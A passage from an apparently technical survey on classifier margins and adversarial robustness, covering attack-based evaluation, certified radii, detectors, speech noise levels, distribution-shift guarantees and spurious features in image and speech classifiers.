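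The usual defence, *adversarial training*, instead lowers the loss at the worst change an attack can find within a fixed limit ε. Ding and colleagues show that this can fail to increase the margin if ε is larger than the margin. In the example, with ε = 1, training could change the lead from 2 − 4z to 0.5 − 1.5z. The lead at z = 1 would improve from −2 to −1, but the boundary would move closer, from 0.5 to 0.33. The measured margins fit this account. After adversarial training with an L2 limit of 2.5 on CIFAR-10, 37.8% of 500 sampled training images had estimated margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training.

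MMA training stops enlarging an image's margin once it reaches a chosen maximum. With a maximum of 32/255 in the L-infinity norm, the CIFAR-10 network classified 84.36% of unaltered images correctly and 47.18% under attacks of up to 8/255. A network adversarially trained at 8/255 classified 85.14% and 46.47% correctly. The difference in accuracy under attack was larger at 16/255, where the MMA network classified 18.91% correctly and the other network 12.33%.

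Ding and colleagues attacked the networks in this comparison with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. They attacked each network from ten random starting points and also tried the changes they had found for 31 other networks, for a total of 320 attempts per image. As a check, they also ran a gradient-free attack on 100 images, and it found nothing that the gradient attacks had missed.

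### The retest with AutoAttack

In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) retested 49 published networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two follow gradients of different losses, a third searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

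For the networks of Ding and colleagues, the results were:

| Data and limit on the change | Unaltered images | Original attacks | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 41.44% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 88.02% | 66.18% | 66.09% |
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | 98.95% | 92.59% | 91.40% |

Most of the difference in the first row comes from an attack that targets each of the nine wrong classes in turn. This attack alone lowered accuracy to 41.74%, while the same attack without a target class left it at 50.26%. The retest also moved an adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues ahead of MMA. Its published accuracy of 47.04% was almost the same as MMA's, but it kept 44.04% under AutoAttack.

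A large number of attempts does not make an attack equally strong against every network. Ding and colleagues also ran their 320 attempts on a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, and its accuracy under attack was 52.92%. AutoAttack gave 53.08% for what appears to be the same network, at an almost identical perturbation limit. The original attacks were therefore about as strong as AutoAttack against TRADES, but they left MMA's accuracy nearly six points higher than AutoAttack did.

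Other defences did much worse. Of the 49 networks, 13 lost more than 10 percentage points and 8 lost more than 30. One MNIST network fell from a published 64.25% to zero. The main results include no network by Elsayed and colleagues, so they do not show how well networks trained with their loss withstand stronger attacks.

### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful attack sets an upper bound on the input margin, but a failed attack proves almost nothing, because the search may have missed an adversarial input. One common reason is *gradient masking*, in which the network's gradients don't help an attacker find the adversarial inputs that exist. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out that defences relying on gradient masking exploit weaknesses in some attacks rather than removing adversarial inputs.

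Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER, a score meant to avoid dependence on attacks. It replaces the steepest slope in Hein and Andriushchenko's certificate with an estimate from sampled points. The method samples 500 batches of 1,024 points within a distance of 5 of the input and records the steepest slope in each batch. It then fits an extreme value distribution, which describes the maxima of random samples, to these slopes and uses the distribution's upper end as the estimate.

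Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels before passing it to an ordinary network. The rounding barely affects the images or the network's answers. But it is a staircase function, flat everywhere except at the jumps, so the sampled slopes are all zero and CLEVER returns its maximum score.

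CLEVER's theory requires a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase function with jumps does not have. Goodfellow therefore replaces the jumps with very narrow ramps. If the ramps occupy one part in 10¹³ of each value's range in an image with 150,528 values, the chance that any of CLEVER's 512,000 sample points lands on a ramp is below 1%. An attacker can still cross the ramps with a small change to the image.

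In their reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng and colleagues compute the slopes as if there were no rounding step. With this method, the average score on an ImageNet network for the most likely wrong class was 0.102 with coarse rounding and 0.142 without it, so rounding no longer inflated the score. The method works if the tester knows about the rounding. Goodfellow had already allowed for such a fix, but his concern was that a tester can't tell from a high score whether something else is hiding the slopes.

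A more basic problem is that the score can be too high even in an ordinary network, as Weng and colleagues' own measurements show. A valid lower bound can never exceed the size of a successful attack on the same image, but on Inception-v3 the score exceeded the size of a successful L2 attack for 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the target class. They note that the excess was fairly small in these cases. But for a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average score against the most likely wrong class was 0.599, while the average successful attack needed a change of 0.262.

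Attack tests are much more informative when a proof is also available. Croce and Hein mention an MNIST network trained to make certification possible. A verifier had proved that its accuracy was at least 93.32% under L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure for those test images lies within a range of 0.64 points. The previously published accuracy under attack was 96.38%.

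### Attack-tested accuracy on CIFAR-10

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained a network on 500 million samples, most of them generated images. On CIFAR-10, it correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% under AutoAttack with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The accuracy under attack was about three points above the previous record.

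This figure is not directly comparable with the 81.7% certified accuracy of the largest LipNeXt, which is for L2 changes of up to 36/255. An L-infinity change of 8/255 can have an L2 norm of 1.74, about twelve times that limit. The 35.84% certified accuracy that *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports is a fairer comparison because it uses the same norm and radius. These two figures come from different networks, so the gap between them reflects both a real difference in robustness and the looseness of both tests.

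Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on datasets of varying size and quality, and fitted formulas to the results. The formulas predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. These are extrapolations for one family of networks and one training method, and a better method could change them.

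Some of the remaining errors may occur because the attacked images no longer clearly show the labelled object. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network misclassified. Assuming people would recognise all the other images, average human accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%. With the help of GPT-4's answers, the team judged 727 of the misclassified images invalid because the labelled object was no longer clear. Some appeared to show an object of another class. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy was 79.49%.

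The study is small and its participants were not independent, but it raises a problem for guarantees as well as attacks. If a change within 8/255 can make people see a picture of a horse as another animal, a certificate at that radius requires the network to keep answering "horse" when that is wrong. A larger certified radius is useful only if the changes within it preserve the true class.

### Score margins as a warning signal

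A classifier can also use its score margin to decide when not to answer. Ngnawé and colleagues propose flagging inputs with small score margins as fragile, which takes only the usual single run of the network. The method depends on score margins and input margins ranking inputs in the same order, a property they call *margin consistency*. The two rankings agreed much more closely in some of their networks than in others.

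Flagging inputs with small margins can miss an attack, because an attacker may push an image past the decision boundary until the wrong class has a large lead. If the network has a known Lipschitz constant L, however, the size of the attack limits that lead. Suppose a change of size at most ε turns the answer from "cat" to "dog". The cat score was ahead at the original image, and the difference between the two scores can change by at most √2 · L · ε, so the dog score can lead by at most that amount. Rejecting every input whose margin is at or below √2 · L · ε therefore catches every successful attack within ε.

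Zhang and colleagues base their detector on this kind of argument. With a valid global constant, the detector's guarantee is essentially the margin theorem in reverse. It has the same drawback as GloRo's abstention class, because it also rejects unaltered images with small margins. For ε = 36/255, the largest LipNeXt's margin exceeds the rejection threshold on at least 81.7% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, so the detector would reject at most 18.3% of them.

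For ordinary networks, whose global constant is unknown or far too large, Zhang and colleagues estimate a local constant by slightly changing the input and observing how the scores respond. They then distinguish attacks that the detector rejects from those whose rejection they can also prove. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected all the attacks tried within the limit, but the rejection could be proved for only 62–82% of them. Taking the largest of several local estimates raised the proven share by up to 34.8 points, but it also caused more false alarms and took longer to run.

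Detectors must also be judged by their false alarms, since rejecting every image would catch every attack. On CIFAR-10, with L2 changes limited to 0.5, one of the detectors rejected 93.6% of unaltered images when used with an ordinarily trained network. Adversarial training of that network lowered the rate to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of the attacks. On ImageNet, with a limit of only 0.1, the rate was 3.6% for a transformer. Detection thus benefits from large margins, as certification does, and becomes much harder as the limit grows.

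### Certified radii as noise levels in speech

The margin theorem also applies to sound, with waveform samples in place of pixels. To compare a certified radius with the noise levels in speech tests, one can convert it into decibels. One second of speech at 8,000 samples per second, with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, has an L2 norm of 0.1 × √8,000 ≈ 8.9. Noise with norm r then gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 · log₁₀(8.9/r) decibels. The table also gives the ratios for ten seconds of speech at the same volume, which has a norm of 28.3.

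| L2 radius | Quietest speech-to-noise ratio covered, 1 second | Same, 10 seconds | Score margin needed if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.141 (36/255) | 36 dB | 46 dB | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 25 dB | 35 dB | 0.71 |
| 1 | 19 dB | 29 dB | 1.41 |
| 2.83 | 10 dB | 20 dB | 4.00 |

A radius of 0.5 therefore covers any noise at least 25 dB below one second of speech, including noise an attacker designs. It also covers noise of the same total energy concentrated in a 10-millisecond burst, which would be only 5 dB below the speech's average level. It does not cover ordinary background noise 10 dB below the speech, whose norm of 2.83 is more than five times the radius.

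Some of the Aurora-2 noise levels are too high for any worst-case guarantee. At 0 dB, the noise has the same norm as the speech, so an attacker could cancel the recording completely. The noise limit is lower if a recogniser has to distinguish two equally loud, uncorrelated recordings. These are 12.6 apart in the one-second example, so no classifier can certify both at a radius above 6.3, which corresponds to 3 dB. A recogniser can still do well in random noise at 0 dB, because random noise is very unlikely to resemble the speech with its sign reversed.

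The L2 norm is also a poor measure of how a change sounds. Doubling the amplitude of a recording makes a change as large as the recording itself, equivalent to noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB. Delaying a 1,000-hertz tone by half a millisecond reverses the sign of every sample except near the ends, which is equivalent to a ratio of −6 dB even though the tone sounds the same. The attack on Whisper in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* exploits the same mismatch between changes in the waveform and changes in the sound.

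### Margins and votes in modern speech systems

Many speaker recognisers use an angular margin loss. The network turns a recording into a vector, and the loss requires the angle between this vector and the true speaker's reference vector to be smaller than the angle to any other reference vector by a set amount, such as 0.2 radians. Only the directions matter, so the network cannot satisfy the loss by scaling up the vectors. However, small changes in the sound can still rotate the vector a lot, and without a limit on this sensitivity, the margin gives no certified radius. To close a gap of 0.2 radians, an attacker has to rotate the recording's vector by at least 0.1 radians. If the vector can rotate by 100 radians per unit of L2 change in the recording, the certified radius is 0.001, which covers only noise at least 79 dB below one second of speech.

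Whisper is a transformer with standard attention, so the margin theorem cannot certify it without further restrictions. Randomised smoothing could, but it would need extreme noise. With 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius is at most about 3.81σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. On one second of speech, the noise has a norm of about 89σ, so the certificate covers only changes at least 27 dB quieter than the noise the recogniser has to withstand. Certifying a radius of 2.83, which corresponds to a change 10 dB quieter than the speech, would take noise 17 dB louder than the speech, whereas the noise in the hardest Aurora-2 test is only 5 dB louder.

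Longer recordings make the problem worse. For ten seconds of speech, the certified change must be at least 37 dB quieter than the smoothing noise. The vote also becomes harder to win if every distinct transcript counts as a separate class. If the recogniser gets each of ten words right under the noise with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the correct transcript gets 35% of the votes, and the standard algorithm cannot certify it. A recogniser for single spoken commands would avoid this, since the correct word would get 90% of the votes.

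The vote does give a weaker result about random noise. If a recogniser identifies the right command in 9,900 of 10,000 copies of a recording with white noise added at 10 dB, it will probably be right about 99% of the time when similar noise is added to that recording. This estimate requires no margin or Lipschitz constant, but it applies only to the kind of noise used in the test. Engine noise at 10 dB is not white, so the vote gives no guarantee for it, and the noise is far too loud for the worst-case certificate to cover.

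## Proofs and experiments under distribution shift

A certified radius applies to one input, but certificates can give a guarantee about a whole shifted data set if every new input is a modified copy of an original one with the same true class.

### Accuracy after the inputs have moved

Suppose every input in a test set moves by less than r in the L2 norm and keeps its class. If the network classified an input correctly with a certified radius of at least r, it still classifies that input correctly after the move, so accuracy on the moved inputs is at least the certified accuracy at r. The largest LipNeXt that Hu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at r = 0.141. If no test image moves that far, the network still classifies at least 81.7% of them correctly, whether an attacker or a faulty camera caused the changes.

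A limit W on the average movement also gives a guarantee. At most a share W/r of the inputs can move by r or more, since otherwise the average would exceed W. Even if all of these inputs become errors,

accuracy after the shift ≥ certified accuracy at r − W/r.

With W = 0.01 and r = 0.141, the last term is 7.1 percentage points, so accuracy is at least 74.6%.

The inequality holds for every r, so one can pick the radius that gives the highest guarantee. For W = 0.05, the radius 0.141 guarantees an accuracy of only 46.3%. At r = 0.282 the certified accuracy is 68.6%, and the guarantee rises to 50.9%. Using both radii together gives a stronger guarantee. In the worst case, every image with a certified radius below 0.141 becomes an error without moving. Another 13.1% of the images have radii between 0.141 and 0.282, and changing the classifier's answers on all of them takes at least 0.0185 of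 the average movement of 0.05. The remaining 0.0315 can change the answers on at most 11.2% of the images, because each of these has to move by at least 0.282. Accuracy therefore stays at or above 57.4%.

The argument works for any pairing of new inputs with original inputs of the same class, not only for edited copies. The smallest average distance over all such pairings is a *Wasserstein distance*. In principle, one could pair one photographer's images with another's, but if the colour values of two paired CIFAR-10 images typically differ by 0.1, the images are about 5.5 apart, and W/r exceeds 100% at every radius in the LipNeXt results.

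### Guarantees from random changes to the input

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, prove a guarantee of this kind that does not require a Lipschitz constant for the network. Their method adds one random sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each input before the network classifies it. If the Wasserstein distance between the old and new data is W, the accuracy of this randomised classifier changes by at most

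ψ(W) = erf(W / (2√2 · σ)),

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1.

To see why, consider the probability that the network classifies a noisy copy of an input correctly. If the input moves by a distance d, its noisy copies move with it, and their old and new distributions overlap enough that this probability changes by at most ψ(d). Since ψ flattens as d grows, the average drop in probability is at most ψ(W) when inputs move by W on average, and this bound is the one obtained when every input moves by exactly W.

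With σ = 0.5 and W = 0.1, accuracy falls by at most 8.0 percentage points. A classifier with 70% accuracy on noisy inputs from the original source would therefore keep at least 62%. For W = 0.5, the bound on the drop rises to 38 points. The method needs only one run of the network per input, unlike the majority vote in randomised smoothing, but it does not guarantee any individual answer.

Kumar and colleagues also replace the pixel noise with random colour shifts. A colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue values by separate powers of two, then rescales the image so that its highest value is 1. The size of the shift is the L2 norm of the three exponents, so halving all the green values is a shift of size 1. If the green values in a CIFAR-10 image were all 0.5 and the highest value were in another colour, halving them would change the image by an L2 distance of 8, about 19 times the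 largest CIFAR-10 radius in the LipNeXt results. With noise of standard deviation 2 in the exponents, this shift would lower accuracy by at most 20 points.

Some guarantees do not depend on the size of the shift. A hue shift rotates every colour by the same angle around the colour circle. If the program first applies a random rotation, with all angles equally likely, the network receives the same distribution of pictures whatever the shift. Kumar and colleagues obtained a similar effect for colour shifts by keeping one randomly chosen colour channel, and certified an accuracy of 87.1% on CIFAR-10 for shifts of any size. In their tests, the certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of a network trained without colour changes, and for small shifts it was close to that of a network trained with them.

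The drawback is that the designer has to choose the type of change in advance. Under the colour model, a picture with different colours and a new background is infinitely far from the original. Kumar and colleagues say that such fixed distances may not suit changes in weather or facial expression. The speech researchers, by contrast, wanted a margin to help against unforeseen noise.

The distance W is also hard to measure. Since the pairing has to match the classes, computing W requires labels for the new data. Without labels, one can compute only the distance between the inputs, which may be much smaller because it allows a cat to be paired with a dog. If the new data contain a larger share of cats than the old data, no complete pairing exists and W is infinite. With labels, one can measure the accuracy directly. The guarantee is therefore most useful when the cause of the shift is known,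 for example when a camera's manufacturer specifies the largest possible colour error.

### Margin bounds for domain adaptation

Domain adaptation is training with labelled data from an old source and unlabelled data from a new one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, prove a margin bound for this setting:

error on the new source ≤ margin loss on the old source + discrepancy + λ.

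The margin loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct answer with a score margin of at least 2ρ, and between 0 and 1 for a correct answer with a smaller margin. The user sets the threshold ρ.

The discrepancy is the largest possible difference between a second network's margin losses on the two sources, with the first network's answers used in place of the labels, so estimating it requires no labels from the new source. To compute it, one searches for a second network that reproduces the first network's answers by a clear margin on the old source but not on the new one. The last term, λ, is the smallest total margin loss that any single network could have on the two sources, and it depends on the new source's labels.

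If the three terms are 3%, 10% and 2%, the error on the new source is at most 15%. Now suppose the new source contains the same inputs with the two class labels swapped. A network that fits the old source perfectly has no margin loss there, and the discrepancy is zero because the inputs are identical, but the network's error on the new source is 100%. The bound still holds only because λ is at least 100%, as any network that is right on one source is wrong on the other. The label swap cannot be detected from unlabelled data.

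Zhang and colleagues note that λ can be small if the set of available networks is rich enough. But a richer set also contains more candidates for the second network, which can increase the discrepancy. If the two sources have no inputs in common, a flexible enough network can match the first one on every input from the old source and disagree with it on every input from the new source, so the discrepancy is close to 100%. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022), a survey, makes the same objection to two related discrepancies and adds that sets of this size are common in deep learning.

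The finite-sample version also has complexity terms like those in the same-source bounds. One contains the factor 2k²/ρ, where k is the number of classes, so for ImageNet's 1,000 classes the factor is two million divided by ρ. Zhang and colleagues use the discrepancy mainly as a training objective and report the best accuracy at the time on several adaptation tasks. Training this way can improve a network's performance on the new source, but it leaves the value of λ unknown.

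### Noise, blur, small movements and accents

Ordinary corruptions are usually far larger than certified radii. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by a modest amount, but its L2 norm is about 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.5. LipNeXt's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to 55.8% at a radius of only 0.42. To stay within that radius, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.008, or two brightness steps.

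Movement and blur mainly affect the edges of objects. Suppose the left half of a picture is black and the right half is white. Moving the edge between them by one pixel changes all three colour values of 32 pixels from 0 to 1, so the L2 norm of the change is √96 = 9.8. If a blur instead replaces every pixel with the average of itself and its two horizontal neighbours, the columns on either side of the edge change by one third, and the norm is √(192/9) = 4.6. Both changes would be much smaller in a picture of a cloudless sky. The one-pixel movement would stay within 0.42 only if the two sides of the edge differed by at most 11 brightness steps.

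A recording in a new accent has no original to compare it with. Even in an artificial example where only one vowel changes, the change is large. In the earlier recording, with 8,000 samples per second and a typical amplitude of 0.1, replacing a vowel lasting a tenth of a second with an unrelated sound of the same loudness produces a change with an L2 norm of 4.0, eight times a radius of 0.5. Accents can also break the assumption that the class stays the same. One speaker's "pen" may sound like another speaker's "pin", and a certificate around that sound guarantees the same transcription for both speakers, which must be wrong for one of them.

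A change outside the certified radius need not cause an error. Consider a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images and an image at distance 0.42 from the decision boundary. The certified radius is also 0.42, the largest it can be. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate is typically about 13 times larger than this radius, so the certificate covers almost no noisy copies of the image. But only the component of the noise towards the boundary can change the prediction, and its standard deviation is just 0.1. It would have to exceed 4.2 standard deviations to do so, which happens about once in 75,000 attempts.

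The effects of blur and movement are less predictable than those of noise because they are not random, and they may move an input mostly towards the decision boundary or mostly away from it. A network that gives the same scores for every position of an object is unaffected by movement, even if its certified radius is tiny.

The main results of Hu and colleagues cover unaltered images and worst-case changes, so they do not establish how LipNeXt performs on blurred or noisy pictures. Running it on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the same images, would measure this directly. A fair comparison would need an ordinary network with similar accuracy on unaltered images, since otherwise better recognition in general could be mistaken for a benefit of the certificate.

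### How the largest margin can favour a spurious feature

A margin may be too small for the shift, but increasing it can also make the classifier worse on shifted data. A *spurious feature* is a property that correlates with the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. For example, in photographs of cows and camels, most cows may stand on grass and most camels on sand. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, ask why classifiers use the background even when the animal's shape identifies it perfectly.

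A case with two numbers per picture shows the mechanism. Let the first number describe the shape, with positive values for cows and negative ones for camels, and let the second describe the background, with 2 for grass and −2 for sand. Most training cows are at (1, 2), and a few, photographed on sand, are at (5, −2). The camels are at the mirror-image points, (−1, −2) and (−5, 2). Two linear classifiers without an offset fit these data:

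| | Shape only | Largest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for shape and background | (1, 0) | (1/3, 1/3) |
| Length of the weight vector | 1 | 0.47 |
| Distance from the boundary to the nearest training example | 1 | 2.12 |
| Score of a typical cow on grass, (1, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Score of the same cow on sand, (1, −2) | 1 | −1/3 |

A support vector machine chooses the second classifier because its weights are smaller. This classifier's input margin on the training data is more than twice the first's, but it mistakes a typical cow for a camel when the background changes. The certificate still holds, because it only covers shifts smaller than 2.12 and the background has moved by 4.

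This failure occurs because the rare examples lie farther from the shape-only boundary than the common ones do. The correlation between animal and background is not enough to cause it. If the few cows on sand were at (1, −2) instead, the classifier would have to give cows a score of at least 1 both with and without grass. The smallest weights that do this are (1, 0), so the support vector machine would ignore the background however rare such cows were.

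Chance can easily make a larger group of training images harder to fit by shape alone. Suppose 1% of all cows have a shape that is hard to recognise, regardless of background. A sample of 1,000 cows on grass will contain about ten of them, while a sample of 20 cows on sand has an 82% chance of containing none. Fitting the cows on grass by shape alone then takes larger weights than fitting the cows on sand. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed this pattern for linear classifiers on features of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, where the length of the max-margin weight vector grew with the number of training examples.

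Their theorem covers a class of tasks in which the reliable features determine the label and the spurious feature takes the values +1 and −1. Let q be the length of the shortest weight vector that fits the rare group using reliable features only, divided by the length of the shortest one that fits all the data that way. The max-margin weight on the spurious feature, w, then satisfies

1 − 2√q ≤ w ≤ 1/q − 1.

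For q = 0.04, the weight w is at least 0.6. Reversing the spurious feature lowers the score margin by 2w, or at least 1.2, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified. For q = 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11, and a reversal lowers the margin by at most 0.22. For q above 0.25, the lower bound on the weight is negative, so it does not show that the classifier relies on the spurious feature.

Deep networks showed related failures in experiments. Nagarajan and colleagues added a coloured line to CIFAR-10 images, with the colour correlated with the class only during training. A ResNet lost at least 10% of its accuracy when this correlation was removed. In another test, most training pictures of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, with no link between tint and animal. Accuracy still fell by at least 20% when all the test pictures were green. The researchers attribute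 this drop to a less visible correlation between the animal and the differences between colour channels. The theorem is about linear classifiers, so it offers an explanation for these failures in deep networks but does not prove it.

Ordinary training can produce a classifier that relies on a spurious feature even when the max-margin classifier does not. At the start, all examples have similar losses, so the first steps of gradient descent follow the average association between features and labels. If the spurious feature agrees with the label in a fraction p of the examples, its weight initially grows in proportion to 2p − 1. With further training, its influence relative to the reliable features shrinks, but only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues copied examples from the common group until that group outnumbered the rare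 one by ten to one. Copying does not change the max-margin classifier, but networks trained on the copied data relied more on the spurious feature.

### Equal margins in place of large ones

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show that a max-margin classifier can depend more on a spurious feature than on a perfectly reliable one. In their model, each input consists of a spurious feature equal to +B or −B, a reliable feature equal to the label (+1 or −1), and many random numbers. Their theorem applies if B is large, few examples contradict the spurious feature, and there are enough random numbers.

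The classifier can use the random numbers to memorise the exceptions. Suppose B is 10, there are 400 random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and the spurious feature points to the wrong label in only one of about 1,000 training examples. A weight of 0.2 on the spurious feature adds 2 to the score margin of every ordinary example and subtracts 2 from that of the exception. Suppose also that the weights on the random numbers are 0.01 times the exception's own random numbers, multiplied by its label. These weights add about 4 to the exception's margin and typically change the others by only 0.2. The classifier then labels all the training data correctly, and its weight vector has a length of about 0.28, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses only the reliable feature. However, it misclassifies a new exception, with a score margin of about −2.

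Puli and colleagues observed this failure in a linear classifier with 300 features and 1,000 training examples. The spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the training data and stayed below 40% on the test data. It had fewer weights than training examples, so having too many parameters cannot explain the failure.

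Their remedy is to aim for equal score margins. In their linear model, if there are more examples than features and every training example has the same positive margin, the classifier must use only the reliable feature. They therefore propose losses that increase again once a margin passes a target. One of them treats a margin m above the target u as if it were 2u − m, so with a target of 1, a margin of 3 gets the same loss as a margin of −1. Another adds a penalty on the squared score.

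They tested four such losses on three data sets with known spurious features. The networks had to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where the spurious feature is gender; tell water birds from land birds in Waterbirds, where it is the background; and detect toxic comments in CivilComments, where it is the mention of certain demographic groups. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as water birds on land. Just Train Twice is an older method that trains one network to find difficult examples and a second one that gives them more weight. "With group labels" means the researchers could use the spurious feature to choose the training settings.

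| Data | Choice of settings | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Four margin-control losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | With group labels | 72.8% | 75.2% | 79.4–82.8% |
| Waterbirds | With group labels | 70.8% | 71.7% | 75.9–80.5% |
| CivilComments | With group labels | 60.1% | 69.9% | 67.8–69.9% |
| CelebA | Without | 57.5% | 53.3% | 70.3–76.7% |
| Waterbirds | Without | 69.1% | 71.7% | 74.5–78.7% |
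| CivilComments | Without | 60.7% | 53.4% | 65.6–67.8% |

The new losses beat ordinary training in every row, and their advantage over Just Train Twice is clearest without group labels. But each figure averages only two runs, and in the first setting the accuracy of ordinary training on CelebA varied by about nine points between runs. It could also change by more than 20 points with other learning rates and weight penalties.

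Equal margins would not have helped with the cows and camels, because the max-margin classifier there already gives every training example a score margin of exactly 1, whereas the shape-only classifier gives margins of 1 and 5. Training with a loss that favours equal margins would therefore produce the classifier that uses the background. The theorem of Puli and colleagues avoids this problem because its reliable feature has only two values. A deep network could map the shape values 1 and 5 to the same score and achieve equal margins without the background, but training with this loss does not guarantee that it would.

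### Large margins far from the training data

A network can also have a large margin on inputs that resemble nothing in its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for ReLU networks. Multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence, the softmax probability of the predicted class, as close to 100% as one likes. This holds as long as no two classes have scores with identical slopes in any of the network's linear regions.

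The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear in each. Because the regions are convex, a straight line that leaves one cannot return to it. An input that moves outward in a fixed direction therefore eventually stays in a single region. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate, and the class whose score grows fastest eventually leads by a growing margin.

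The small network from the discussion of interval bounds behaves this way. For inputs above 0.5, one class leads the other by 2x − 1.5. At x = 1 the lead is 0.5, which corresponds to a confidence of 62%. At x = 10 the lead is 18.5 and the confidence exceeds 99.999999%, even if all the training data lay between 0 and 1. The boundary is at 0.75, so the input margin at x = 10 is 9.25. A certificate of that size would be valid even if the answer made no sense. Limiting the Lipschitz constant to 1 does not prevent high confidence far from the training data, because a lead with a gentle slope also grows without limit.

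Pixel values cannot grow without limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore measured the confidence of image networks on unfamiliar pictures. They compared ordinary training with a method called ACET, which also trains the network to have low confidence on noise images and on the worst nearby images that an attack can find. The average confidence of two networks trained on CIFAR-10 was:

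| Pictures | Ordinary training | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 11.2% |

With ten classes, confidence in the top class cannot fall below 10%. ACET almost reached this minimum on noise but made no difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like those in CIFAR-10. Confidence also still grew as inputs were scaled up, in line with the theorem. After ACET, noise images typically had to be multiplied by 45 to reach 99.9% confidence, compared with 8 after ordinary training.

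Other designs can avoid the problem. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to the training examples, assign nearly equal probability to every class far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that the original classes then cannot reach arbitrarily high confidence. In ReLU networks, the extra class eventually dominates them. Rejecting inputs with small score margins, as GloRo does, does not avoid the problem, because the far-away inputs that cause it have large margins.

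### Predicting accuracy without new labels

A network's confidence often falls on shifted data, which may indicate how much its accuracy has fallen. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses this to estimate accuracy on a new source. Its method, Average Thresholded Confidence, uses labelled data from the old source to choose a threshold such that the share of answers with confidence above it equals the network's accuracy. For example, if the network gets 90% right and 90% of its answers have confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If only 75% of its answers on the new source exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

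Garg and colleagues report that this estimate was two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. Their tests covered several types of networks and shifts, including corrupted images, newly collected versions of old data sets and subgroups that were missing from the training data. However, they give no guarantee and prove that no method can work for every shift. Without further assumptions, one can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the available data also determine the correct label probabilities for each new input.

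Unlabelled data alone cannot always determine a classifier's accuracy after a shift, because two shifts can produce identical unlabelled data and different accuracies. Suppose half the animals in the old source are cats and half are dogs, and 90% of the cats but only 30% of the dogs have pointed ears. A classifier that answers "cat" for pointed ears and "dog" otherwise is right 80% of the time. In the new source, 84% of the animals have pointed ears. One explanation is that 90% of the animals are now cats, and the share of each species with pointed ears has not changed. Accuracy is then 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%. Another is that cats still make up 75% of the animals with pointed ears and 12.5% of the rest. Accuracy is then 0.84 × 75% + 0.16 × 87.5% = 77%.

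Spurious features can make the confidence estimate either accurate or badly wrong. The max-margin classifier for cows and camels gets every training example right with a margin of 1, so the natural threshold is 1. When a typical cow appears on sand, the classifier answers "camel" with a margin of only 1/3, and the method correctly counts this as an error. On a more extreme background with the value −5, the classifier still answers "camel", but its margin of 4/3 is above the threshold, so the method counts the answer as correct.

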